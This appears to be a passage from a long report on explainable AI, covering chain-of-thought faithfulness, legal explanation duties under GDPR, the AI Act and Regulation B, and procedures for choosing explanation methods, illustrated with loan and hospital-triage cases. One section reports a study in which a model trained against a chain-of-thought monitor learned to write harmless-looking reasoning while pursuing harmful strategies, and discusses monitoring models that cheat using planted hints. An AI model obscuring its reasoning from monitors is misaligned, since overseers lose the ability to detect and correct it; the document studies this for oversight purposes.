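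Barez and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that a language model carries out many computations in parallel, while a text can present only one sequence of steps. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the size of the sum and others that drew on memorised patterns. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the digits and carrying the one.

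### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They gave hints to three fairly small models and found that at least 80% of the texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. In one of several other tests on the same texts, they replaced the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For one model, it changed in about 20–40% of cases with the professor's hint, so some of the texts had affected the answer despite omitting the hint.

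A further analysis found that a hint can influence the answer partly through the text the model writes, even when that text doesn't mention the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write an argument for B, which then makes the model more likely to answer B. An auditor who reads the argument won't learn about the professor's opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many texts for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k texts would mention the hint:

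faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the model switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor's hint, the average for one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, more samples made little difference. The paper interprets a curve that rises with k as evidence that the texts are incomplete, and a flat one as evidence of genuine unfaithfulness.

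This interpretation is doubtful, because the probability of at least one mention rises with k whenever some texts mention the hint. If each text had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the probability for 16 texts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user normally reads one text, so the relevant figure for that user is 13%.

What the recipient wants to know also matters more than whether the omission counts as unfaithful. An auditor checking whether a model defers to authority needs to know about the professor, so a text that leaves him out doesn't fit that purpose, even if everything in it is true.

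### Using the text without trusting it

A chain of thought can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe the model's computation. A student can check each step of the triangle calculation without knowing how the model found the answer. Barez and colleagues consider a similar case in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar past examples but justifies it with textbook medicine, which a doctor can verify. They warn that the justification may also hide a bias and lead the doctor to trust the model too much. A chain of thought is safest to use as an argument when the reader can check the conclusion from it, as with the routes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes.

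People can also use the text as a warning sign, for example to catch a model cheating on a task. This can work even if some texts are incomplete, as long as cheating often leaves some trace in the text. Suppose a model relies on a planted hint in 40 of 100 answers, and its text mentions doing so in ten of those 40 and in none of the other 60. An auditor who looks for such mentions will flag ten answers, all correctly. But 30 of the remaining 90 answers also relied on the hint, so the absence of a mention is little reassurance. Real texts can also produce false alarms, because a model may mention a hint that didn't affect its answer.

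Recent research uses the term monitorability for how well an observer can detect such influences from the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that monitorability varies sharply between model families, and that a model can seem faithful but be hard to monitor because its text omits key factors. So a developer can't assume that a monitor that works on one model will work on another.

Training can also make the warnings disappear. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended partly on a monitor of its chain of thought. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. A developer who wants to use the chain of thought as a warning sign therefore has reason not to reward the model for making it look good.

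## Legal duties to explain and the methods used to meet them

A developer can choose what to use a chain of thought for, but a lender that rejects an applicant has less freedom because the law entitles the applicant to certain information. European and American rules differ on who receives the explanation and what that person should be able to do with it.

| Rule | Recipient | What the recipient should be able to do | Position in October 2026 |
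|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person subject to an automated decision | Contest the decision | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation that uses a high-risk system | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision based on such a system | Understand the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Starting date disputable |
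| Regulation B (US) | Refused credit applicant | Learn the principal reasons | In force |
| Model-risk guidance (US) | Bank staff and supervisors | Check that a model is sound | New version since April 2026, not binding |

### A refused phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) concluded that the GDPR contained no such general right and that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) would have to settle what it did require.

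The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the rating was made, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

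Even if the statement about weighting was true, it was of little use to her. In the loan example, income and debt also have equal weight, but income raises the score and debt lowers it. An applicant who knew only the weights could not tell which had counted against her.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It said the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible.

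An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. A shorter explanation is easier to understand but harder to verify. If a company objects that the details are trade secrets, a court or authority can examine them in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

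The law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) summarises the ruling as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". This is slightly too strong, because the CJEU found only that disclosing a complex formula is not enough. The lender's formula in the loan example fits on one line, so giving the applicant the formula, her data and the pass mark of 6 would probably explain the refusal better than any post hoc method.

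Attributions alone are a poor fit for a model that nobody can interpret, because they don't show how close the decision was. The CJEU also indicated that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have changed the result. A counterfactual supplies this, but it may not expose a mistake in the person's file. A copy of the personal data, which Article 15 also provides for, would expose the mistake, so someone who wants to contest a decision needs both the counterfactual and the copy.

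The right to an explanation depends on how much the decision relies on the model. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which treated a credit score itself as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. CK therefore kept this right even though the phone operator used an outside firm. A lender whose officers reach their own decisions and give the score little weight may fall outside the rule.

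### The AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers) to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Bordt and colleagues analysed a draft of the Act with the same aim and doubted that it required explanations in the computer-science sense. The draft called for instructions on matters such as accuracy, known limitations and the data a system needs, along with arrangements for human oversight.

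These instructions may suit the purpose better than attributions. A hospital that wants its doctors to use a diagnostic model appropriately needs to know which kinds of patients the model misdiagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gives it little reason to rely on heatmaps instead.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. An attribution for the model's output provides only part of that explanation. In the Swedish employment service's system, for example, even a perfect explanation of the model's estimate would leave out the thresholds the agency applied.

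The EU has since postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 13 applies from the same dates.

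The date from which Article 86 applies is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) says the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. This suggests people may already have the right to an explanation. However, Article 86 covers only systems that the Act lists as high-risk, and a deployer could argue that the list has no effect until December 2027. An organisation that waits until then to prepare its explanations is taking a legal risk.

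### Two lawful reasons for the same refusal

In the United States, a lender that refuses a credit application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. This duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes the regulation with an official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*.

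According to the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short. The commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, but does not say what the reasons should help the applicant do.

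The commentary describes two ways to select the reasons for a decision based on a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with a group's average and picks the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. The group can be all applicants, or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender may also use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

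The choice of group can change the main reason. Suppose that, in the loan example, applicants who just passed average $50,000 in income, one year of credit history and no debt. Their average score is 5 + 2 − 0 = 7.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Difference | Average, just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Credit history | 2 | 10 | −8 | 2 | 0 |
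| Debt | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 4 | 14 | −10 | 7 | −3 |

The main reason is her credit history if the lender compares her with all applicants, but her debt if it compares her with those who just passed, in which case credit history is no longer listed. Because the formula is linear, the differences are also her SHAP scores for the two baselines. The credit-risk firm interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues hoped to show customers each factor's share of the decision as a percentage. In that format, credit history would account for 80% of the decision in the first comparison and 0% in the second.

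Debt is the more useful reason if she wants the loan soon, since clearing it would raise her score to 6. But the lender does not have to tell her how much to repay. If she paid off half of her $20,000 debt, she would score 5 and the lender would refuse her again.

If the lender's file wrongly shows one year of credit history for an applicant who has had credit for six, comparing her with applicants who just passed would be worse than listing "credit history" on the notice. The listing would prompt her to check the record. The comparison would hide the mistake that led to her denial, because the group's average history is also one year. The lender could serve both purposes by adding the recorded value of each factor and the pass mark to the notice, though the commentary does not require this.

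### Models without a scorecard

The commentary's two methods assume that every factor has its own points, as on a scorecard. A neural network has no such points, so a lender must estimate each factor's contribution, for instance with Shapley values. It is then unclear how the lender can show that its results are "substantially similar" to those of a comparison that nobody can carry out directly.

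The requirement to name only factors that the system scored rules out some explanation methods. The observational version of the Shapley value can credit features the model ignores, so a lender that used it could give a false reason. The interventional version avoids this error, but the lender still has to choose a comparison group.

Regulation B also requires lenders to explain the step that led to the refusal. If an applicant passes the automated score but an employee refuses her after reviewing her record, the reasons must come from the employee's review, even if SHAP can explain the score accurately. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a credit score they used, but under the CFPB commentary, this list does not satisfy Regulation B. The credit score may have been only one part of the lender's decision, so even an accurate explanation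 of it can omit the reason for the refusal.

CFPB guidance once required lenders to give specific reasons even when a model was too complex for them to identify those reasons, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*. A lender in that position would have to find a better explanation method or stop using the model. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB added that lenders could not rely on the reasons in its sample checklist unless those reasons accurately and specifically described why they had refused someone.

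The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left Regulation B and the commentary in place, and these already require accurate reasons. State regulators can also act. Two months after the withdrawal, Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest, whose menu of reasons allegedly left out some of the real ones.

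More recent amendments may make the reasons less useful to some applicants. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None concerns the content of refusal notices, but one removed the "effects test", which allowed challenges to neutral-looking lending rules that disproportionately harmed a protected group. An applicant may learn from a notice that such a rule led to her refusal, but she can no longer challenge it on that ground under Regulation B, though she may still have a claim under other laws.

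### Explanations for bank supervisors

A bank's validation staff and its supervisors want to know whether a model is sound across all its uses, which a list of reasons for one refusal can't show. For 15 years, the main American reference on this was the Federal Reserve's guidance SR 11-7. Three federal banking agencies rescinded it, along with other documents, on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

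The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces their replacement, which covers topics such as testing, monitoring and checking that a model is conceptually sound. The new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it still covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a neural network that scores loan applications but not to a chatbot based on a large language model.

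A bank can no longer justify its choice of an explanation method by citing SR 11-7. The OCC also warns that practices that suit one bank may not suit another that uses a model for a different purpose. Validators can check a credit model by comparing its predictions with actual repayments and by varying the inputs to see whether the score responds sensibly. Attributions may suggest which inputs to vary, but they cannot show that the predictions are accurate.

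### Explaining a decision to an opponent

Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's aims in what they call adversarial situations, where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan, for instance, knows that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision. In a cooperative context, such as when an engineer debugs a model or a company develops a skin-cancer detector with doctors, everyone benefits from the most informative explanation available.

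Opposing interests matter more when a decision has no single correct explanation that an outsider could demand. Bordt and colleagues argue that this is the case for complex models, because every explanation method depends on choices about what to measure. They trained a model made of many decision trees on census data and applied four attribution methods to its prediction for one person. The results differed markedly, including in which feature appeared most important.

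Counterfactuals were not unique either. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The explanations also depended on which of several similarly accurate models the researchers used. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. A provider can therefore shape its explanations while using only accepted methods.

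This does not mean that every explanation is arbitrary. Only one model refused the applicant, so explanations of a different model are irrelevant to her, even if that model would also have refused her. The four attribution methods may also disagree because they answer different questions, as the two comparisons with other borrowers do. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that this is their point, because the provider can choose the question if the law does not specify it.

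That is a strong argument against vague duties, but regulators could address it by specifying the question an explanation must answer. Regulation B partly does this by describing two comparison groups. The CFPB could go further and require one of them, or require lenders to report both. Either rule would reduce the lender's discretion without requiring a unique true explanation.

The German credit example needs a different remedy. A hundred counterfactuals might give the applicant a hundred ways to get the loan, which helps her if she can choose among them. But the lender normally chooses which to show her. A lender could instead let her enter the changes she can make and see which would get her the loan.

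Requiring an interpretable model would remove only some of the ambiguity. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to such models, though they knew of no research on interpretable models in adversarial contexts. Even with the simple loan formula, the lender can lawfully give either credit history or debt as the main reason for the same refusal. The applicant benefits from the formula's simplicity only if she can see it. If she receives only a short list of reasons, the lender still decides what to compare her with.

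### Whether examiners need explanations

Bordt and colleagues also consider an outside examiner acting on behalf of the people affected. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to enter hypothetical cases and see the decisions. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the explanations are useless to an examiner with this access, because she can test the model directly, for instance by comparing refusal rates for men and women in a dataset she has chosen.

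Even with full access to the code and training data, the examiner could confirm only that the provider had implemented SHAP properly, not that SHAP with the provider's settings was the uniquely correct choice. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise the examiner to run her own tests, which agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to query the model. This advice is convincing for an auditor looking for discrimination, because an explanation of one person's case gives little information about how the model treats a group.

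It is less convincing for applicants, who usually have no such access and often can't hire an examiner. An explanation also commits the provider to a claim that others can check. Dun & Bradstreet's account gave CK a very good score, although she had been refused because of its assessment, and the Austrian court treated this as a clear sign that the information was wrong. But a more careful company could have given a misleading explanation without contradicting itself so obviously.

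### Intelligible reasons and true ones

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that the law may not require a unique true explanation. People accept a judge's written reasons for refusing bail without knowing everything that influenced her, provided they can understand the reasons and appeal. Bordt and colleagues themselves report a broad consensus that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable. Hildebrandt, whom they cite, distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining how the system works.

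The reply shows that an explanation can be incomplete and still lawful. But the GDPR and Regulation B do require explanations to be faithful, even if several faithful explanations would satisfy them. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the CFPB commentary requires reasons that describe factors "actually considered or scored". If a lender told the applicant that it had refused her because of her postcode, which its formula does not use, the reason would be unlawful however easy it was to understand.

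A justification may also need information that no explanation method provides. The lender can explain the refusal by pointing to the applicant's debt, but to justify counting debt against her, it needs evidence that borrowers with more debt are more likely to default. Attributions and counterfactuals cannot provide this evidence because they describe only the model. Regulation B does not require the lender to disclose this evidence. If the age of an applicant's car is a principal reason for a refusal, the lender must disclose that factor, even if she cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. She then knows which factor to object to, but has no evidence to judge whether her objection is justified.

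When the law doesn't make the purpose of an explanation clear, organisations are left to decide what counts as a sufficient one, which could cause mismatches. Bordt and colleagues called on legislators to be more specific, and cited a warning that vague duties could become a box-ticking exercise. An analysis of legal texts can't show how often such mismatches happen. The CJEU's ruling of 27 February 2025 identified contesting a decision as the main purpose of a right that companies had interpreted in different ways. Researchers could compare the answers that the same companies gave to similar requests before and after it. If the later answers contained more of what a person needs to contest a decision, this would be some evidence that clarifying the purpose helps, although the answers may also have improved because companies became more afraid of being sued.

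## Procedures for matching the method to the purpose

When the law does not specify the purpose of an explanation, the organisation providing it has to decide. Researchers have proposed several procedures for this. In most of them, the organisation first considers who will receive the explanation and then works out which method to use.

### Asking the recipient

Bhatt and colleagues recommend three steps. An organisation first identifies who will receive the explanation. It then asks these people what type of explanation they want and what the model would have to explain for them to understand, trust or contest a prediction. Finally, it establishes what they will do with the explanation and then consults them again.

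The third step distinguishes between static and dynamic uses. In a static use, people only read the explanation, for example as a quick check or as the reason for a decision. In a dynamic use, they also give feedback, which engineers use to update the model. This distinction is too coarse for choosing a method, because a rejected applicant who still wants a loan and an auditor looking for discrimination would both count as static users. Asking people what type of explanation they want is also risky, because participants in a study by Buçinca and colleagues preferred the type that left them worse at catching mistakes. Bhatt and colleagues based the steps on their interviews and did not test them.

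In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) connect people's questions to the methods that can answer them. They compiled a "question bank" of questions users might ask about an AI system and discussed it with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM. The table is a simplified version of their map from questions to methods.

| User's question | Methods that can answer it, at least in some cases |
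|---|---|
| How does the model work overall? | Ranking of features for the whole model; approximation by a decision tree or rules |
| Why did it make this prediction? | Feature attribution; similar cases; counterfactual; tree or rules |
| Why not a different prediction? | Counterfactual; tree or rules |
| What if this input changed? | Plot of the prediction against one feature, such as an ICE curve; tree or rules |
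| What would produce a different prediction? | Counterfactual; plot against one feature |
| What could change without altering the prediction? | Rules that cover this case; similar cases; plot against one feature |

The question bank also includes questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance. Documentation and test results can answer these without any explanation method.

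Liao and colleagues suggest a design process in which a designer finds out the users' main question, looks up the candidate methods for answering it, and chooses one with a data scientist. The two then adapt the method's output to the users' needs. This process would have helped the refused borrower in the loan example, because she wants to know what would get her the loan and feature attribution is not among the methods listed for that question.

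But if she only asks why the lender refused her, the table allows an attribution, and she again learns about her short credit history. One of the IBM practitioners described a similar problem with LIME, which could attribute a poor sales forecast to a boot cut when she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better.

It therefore helps to ask what the recipient will do with the explanation. Another practitioner, who worked on supply-chain software, said that users need to know why a delivery will be late because their response depends on the reason. A phone call may solve a small problem, but users can't do anything about a delay caused by weather.

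The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the original question bank covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, Liao and colleagues set aside 22 as too specific to particular products and used the rest to extend the bank, for instance with questions about how a system changes over time. This is evidence that the bank covers most of what designers expect users to ask, but Liao and colleagues did not test whether it leads to better choices of method. They interviewed designers instead of users, all from one company.

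### Who, what and how

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, divide the design of an explanation into who needs it, what it should explain and how to deliver it. The first step considers the recipients' goals and their knowledge of the field and of the technology. The second compares methods by four properties:

- whether they explain one prediction or the whole model
- whether they describe the effects of inputs or the model's internal mechanisms
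- whether they need access to the model's internals
- how much time and computing they require

The last step is to choose between numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary hospital whose model predicts which heart-failure patients will return within 30 days. A clinician needs an explanation of the prediction for one patient, and it "must support actionable interventions". The method must also require little computing. Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP and suggest a bar chart showing the contributions of a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15).

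This is a mismatch because nobody can undo an emergency admission, and the score doesn't show whether treating the low sodium would reduce the patient's risk. Low sodium may only be a sign of severe illness. The chart's suggested caption also lists earlier readmissions instead of blood pressure, so the clinician would see two different sets of causes.

The process allowed this choice because none of the four properties concerns what the recipient can do with the answer. Dhar and colleagues' table recommends counterfactuals for people such as clinicians, and methods like SHAP for developers and auditors, though they describe these pairings as starting points. But a counterfactual would not have been enough either, because it shows what would change the model's prediction. A clinician choosing a treatment needs evidence, such as from a clinical trial, of what would improve the patient's health.

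Dhar and colleagues warn that clinicians may trust the chart too much. They call the example a thought experiment and leave testing the process to future work.

### Defining success

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-point checklist for papers on explainability. A paper should define its objective precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that fits the objective, describe a concrete use, and evaluate the explanation with people in its intended setting. They consider "helps trust" too vague to count as a concrete use.

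A hospital could ask a supplier for the same things. The readmission chart would fail the last point because nobody has tested whether it helps clinicians treat patients. But the checklist is better for rejecting poorly supported methods than for finding a suitable one, and almost a quarter of the respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had not known which method to choose. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the checklist is realistic because earlier papers have met each point separately, but they have not tested whether using it improves research or practice.

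An organisation also has to decide what kind of test is sufficient. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses the real task and its real users. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of doctors who make diagnoses with the system's help, and whose performance researchers compare with a baseline.
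- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses people but simplifies the task. Examples in *Explain To Decide* (2023) include choosing between two explanations and forward simulation, which means predicting the model's output.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. A formal property, such as the size of a decision tree, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

The simpler tests are useful for discarding bad candidates early, but Buçinca and colleagues' experiments show that results from a simplified task can lead researchers to choose the wrong explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat the value of a property such as sparsity, the use of few features, as a hypothesis. If sparser explanations don't improve doctors' decisions, sparsity is a poor measure of explanation quality for doctors.

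According to *Explanation from Specification* (2020), Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a matrix with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each cell would show how well that method had performed on that task. This would be a better guide than Liao and colleagues' table because it would contain measured results instead of expert judgement. But filling it reliably requires human tests, and few of the papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' review claimed to include any.

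### Simulated users

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose a cheaper way to choose which explanations to test in a user study. They train an algorithm to answer the question participants would be asked, using the information participants would see, including the explanation. The algorithm's accuracy on new cases measures how useful that information is for answering the question. They tested the method on forward simulation, debugging and counterfactual reasoning, and report that it can identify which explanations will help people.

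An algorithm given only a feature's Shapley value may do no better than guessing whether a small increase in that feature would raise a model's output, because the value can be the same whether the output rises or falls. If so, testing the algorithm would show that Shapley values don't suit this question, without the need for human participants.

When an explanation is tested on an algorithm instead of a person, a good result is less informative than a bad one. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier found signs of spurious signals in saliency maps that looked unremarkable to people, so an explanation that helps an algorithm may still be useless to a person. Only a user study can show whether it helps people. A bad result isn't conclusive either if real users have knowledge that the algorithm lacks.

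### A triage model from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model in its emergency department. The model estimates the risk that a patient will become critically ill within a day, based on age, symptoms and vital signs. A triage nurse uses the estimate to decide how soon a doctor should see the patient. The hospital's board asks the supplier for "explainability", and the supplier offers SHAP scores.

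The board has not specified a recipient. A nurse, a patient who complains about the wait and the safety team that approves the model would all need different information. The hospital starts with the nurse and writes down the purpose:

*With the explanation, triage nurses should give higher priority to at least 10 percentage points more of the patients whose risk the model underestimates, and to at most 5 points more of those whose risk it estimates correctly.*

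This names a recipient, a decision and a measure of success. The second limit is necessary because nurses could meet the first by giving everyone higher priority. The hospital then lists the candidates:

| Candidate | What the nurse would learn | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of features for the whole model | What matters most across all patients | Discard, because it is the same for every patient |
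| Counterfactual | What change would make the model rate the patient as urgent | Discard, because it does not show whether the present estimate is too low |
| Training-point ranking | Which past patients most affected the estimate | Discard, because they may be outliers who do not resemble this patient |
| SHAP scores | How each recorded value moved the estimate away from the average | Test |
| Warning about missing or unusual values | Where the estimate may be unreliable | Test |

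SHAP scores could help a nurse catch a typing error. If she measured an oxygen level of 79% but entered 97%, the scores would show oxygen lowering the patient's risk, and she might notice the mistake. But she could also notice it if the screen just displayed the recorded values. A fair test would therefore compare showing SHAP scores with the recorded values to showing the recorded values alone. SHAP scores are unlikely to help if the problem is something missing from the record, such as the patient's confusion.

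Before involving nurses, the hospital can run a simulation in which it trains two algorithms to identify patients whose risk the model underestimated. One algorithm is trained on past patients' risk estimates and recorded values, and the other on the same information plus SHAP scores. To represent what a nurse knows from the bedside, the hospital can insert typing errors into some records and give both algorithms the correct measurements separately. If SHAP scores do not improve the result, there is less reason to test them in the user study.

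For the user study, nurses assess 200 past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. The model underestimated the risk for 40 of them and got the other 160 right. The hospital randomly assigns each nurse to one of three displays. The results below are invented.

| Display | Underestimated patients given higher priority | Correctly estimated patients given higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and recorded values | 45% | 10% |
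| The same with SHAP scores | 48% | 19% |
| The same with warnings | 57% | 13% |

Given these results, the hospital should drop the SHAP scores, even if nurses like them. The scores helped with only 3 percentage points more of the underestimated patients and led to unnecessary priority for 9 percentage points more of the others. The warnings meet both limits. The hospital must set the limits before it sees the results, or someone who prefers one explanation could adjust them afterwards.

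The hospital also needs about 390 assessments of underestimated patients for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. At 40 assessments per nurse, that means at least ten nurses per display, and more in practice because one nurse's assessments tend to resemble each other. A small hospital might need to run the study with other hospitals. A successful explanation would still need a trial in the emergency department, where nurses are in a hurry and can see the patient.

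### Doing without a post hoc explanation

The hospital could instead use a model that nurses can read, such as a scorecard that adds points for a low oxygen level or a fast heart rate. Cynthia Rudin, one of Moshkovitz and colleagues' co-authors, argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people making high-stakes decisions should choose a model they can read over an opaque one with explanations added. A scorecard doesn't need a separate explanation method, which could misrepresent the calculation, and the safety team can inspect every rule.

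The main objection to a simpler model is that it may be less accurate. Rudin disputes that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. The hospital doesn't need to settle this in general, because it can train both kinds of model on the same records and compare them on later patients. If the complex model identifies 90 of 100 critically ill patients and the scorecard identifies 89 with the same number of false alarms, the hospital loses little by using the scorecard. If the scorecard identifies only 75, the hospital would need a very good reason to prefer it.

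The choice between the models should depend on how well nurses decide with each one, since nurses make the final decision. A slightly less accurate scorecard could lead to better decisions if nurses can correct its mistakes. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a model's formula were sometimes worse at correcting its largest errors. The hospital should therefore include the scorecard in the user study instead of assuming that nurses will use it well.

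The safety team needs to know which patients the model tends to get wrong. The team can test this directly by comparing the model's estimates with outcomes for different ages and symptoms, and by changing one value at a time to see whether the estimate responds sensibly. Suppose staff have always treated chest pain quickly, so few patients with chest pain became critically ill. The model may have learned to associate chest pain with lower risk. The team can detect this by adding chest pain to otherwise identical records and checking whether the estimated risk falls.

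The team can then warn nurses that the model underestimates the risk for patients with chest pain. One of Liao and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on medical imaging, described a similar need to tell users that "we know this fails in this way". With such a warning, nurses know when to be sceptical, although the warning doesn't explain individual estimates.

### Correcting readings that go too far

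Even if the hospital adopts an explanation, nurses may draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues developed a chatbot called Explanation Navigator to correct such misreadings. When a user asks a question that the displayed explanation can't answer, the chatbot explains why and provides another explanation that can.

An earlier version provided only the second explanation, and this did not reliably correct misunderstandings in Xuan and colleagues' nine interviews. One participant read about SHAP scores but still believed that the features changed in a counterfactual must be the important ones.

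Xuan and colleagues then tested the new version online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves for a credit application. One group saw only the explanation with a short note. Another used a chatbot that described the explanation's limits but did not provide a second explanation. A third used the full Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

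Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct responses | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answer not in the explanation | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, answer not in the explanation | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
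| SHAP, answer in the explanation | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

People who used the chatbot also got better at the questions that could be answered from the explanation. They would have got worse at these if the chatbot had only taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. Extra practice may account for part of the improvement, because the chatbot groups spent over five minutes longer on the study. It is unlikely to account for the Navigator's advantage over the more limited chatbot, since those two groups took almost the same time.

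The online study had no group that received a second explanation without hearing about the limits of the first. The claim that people need both therefore rests partly on the nine interviews. Most participants also had little technical knowledge, so the results may not apply to engineers or doctors.

In an exploratory analysis by a language model, 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond the displayed explanation. The requirement to ask at least five questions per applicant probably raised this figure, but the result still suggests that one explanation rarely covers everything a person wants to know. The Navigator partly automates Liao and colleagues' approach by choosing an explanation to fit each question. The study shows that choosing explanations this way can help people understand what an explanation means, but it did not test whether they made better decisions.

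### Testing the procedures themselves

Experiments support Chen, Johnson and colleagues' simulations and the Navigator for narrower tasks, but neither experiment tested whether they help organisations choose better methods. The three steps, the question bank, the who-what-how process and the checklist are based on argument, supported in some cases by interviews or surveys.

Researchers could test these procedures with the triage case. They could give several teams the same model and the same request for "explainability", and randomly assign each team one of the procedures or none. Nurses would then use the explanations the teams had chosen, and researchers would measure how often the nurses corrected the model's mistakes. Teams should also be free to recommend a scorecard, a warning or no explanation, because a procedure that always ends in an explanation can't identify the cases where the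 hospital would be better off without one.
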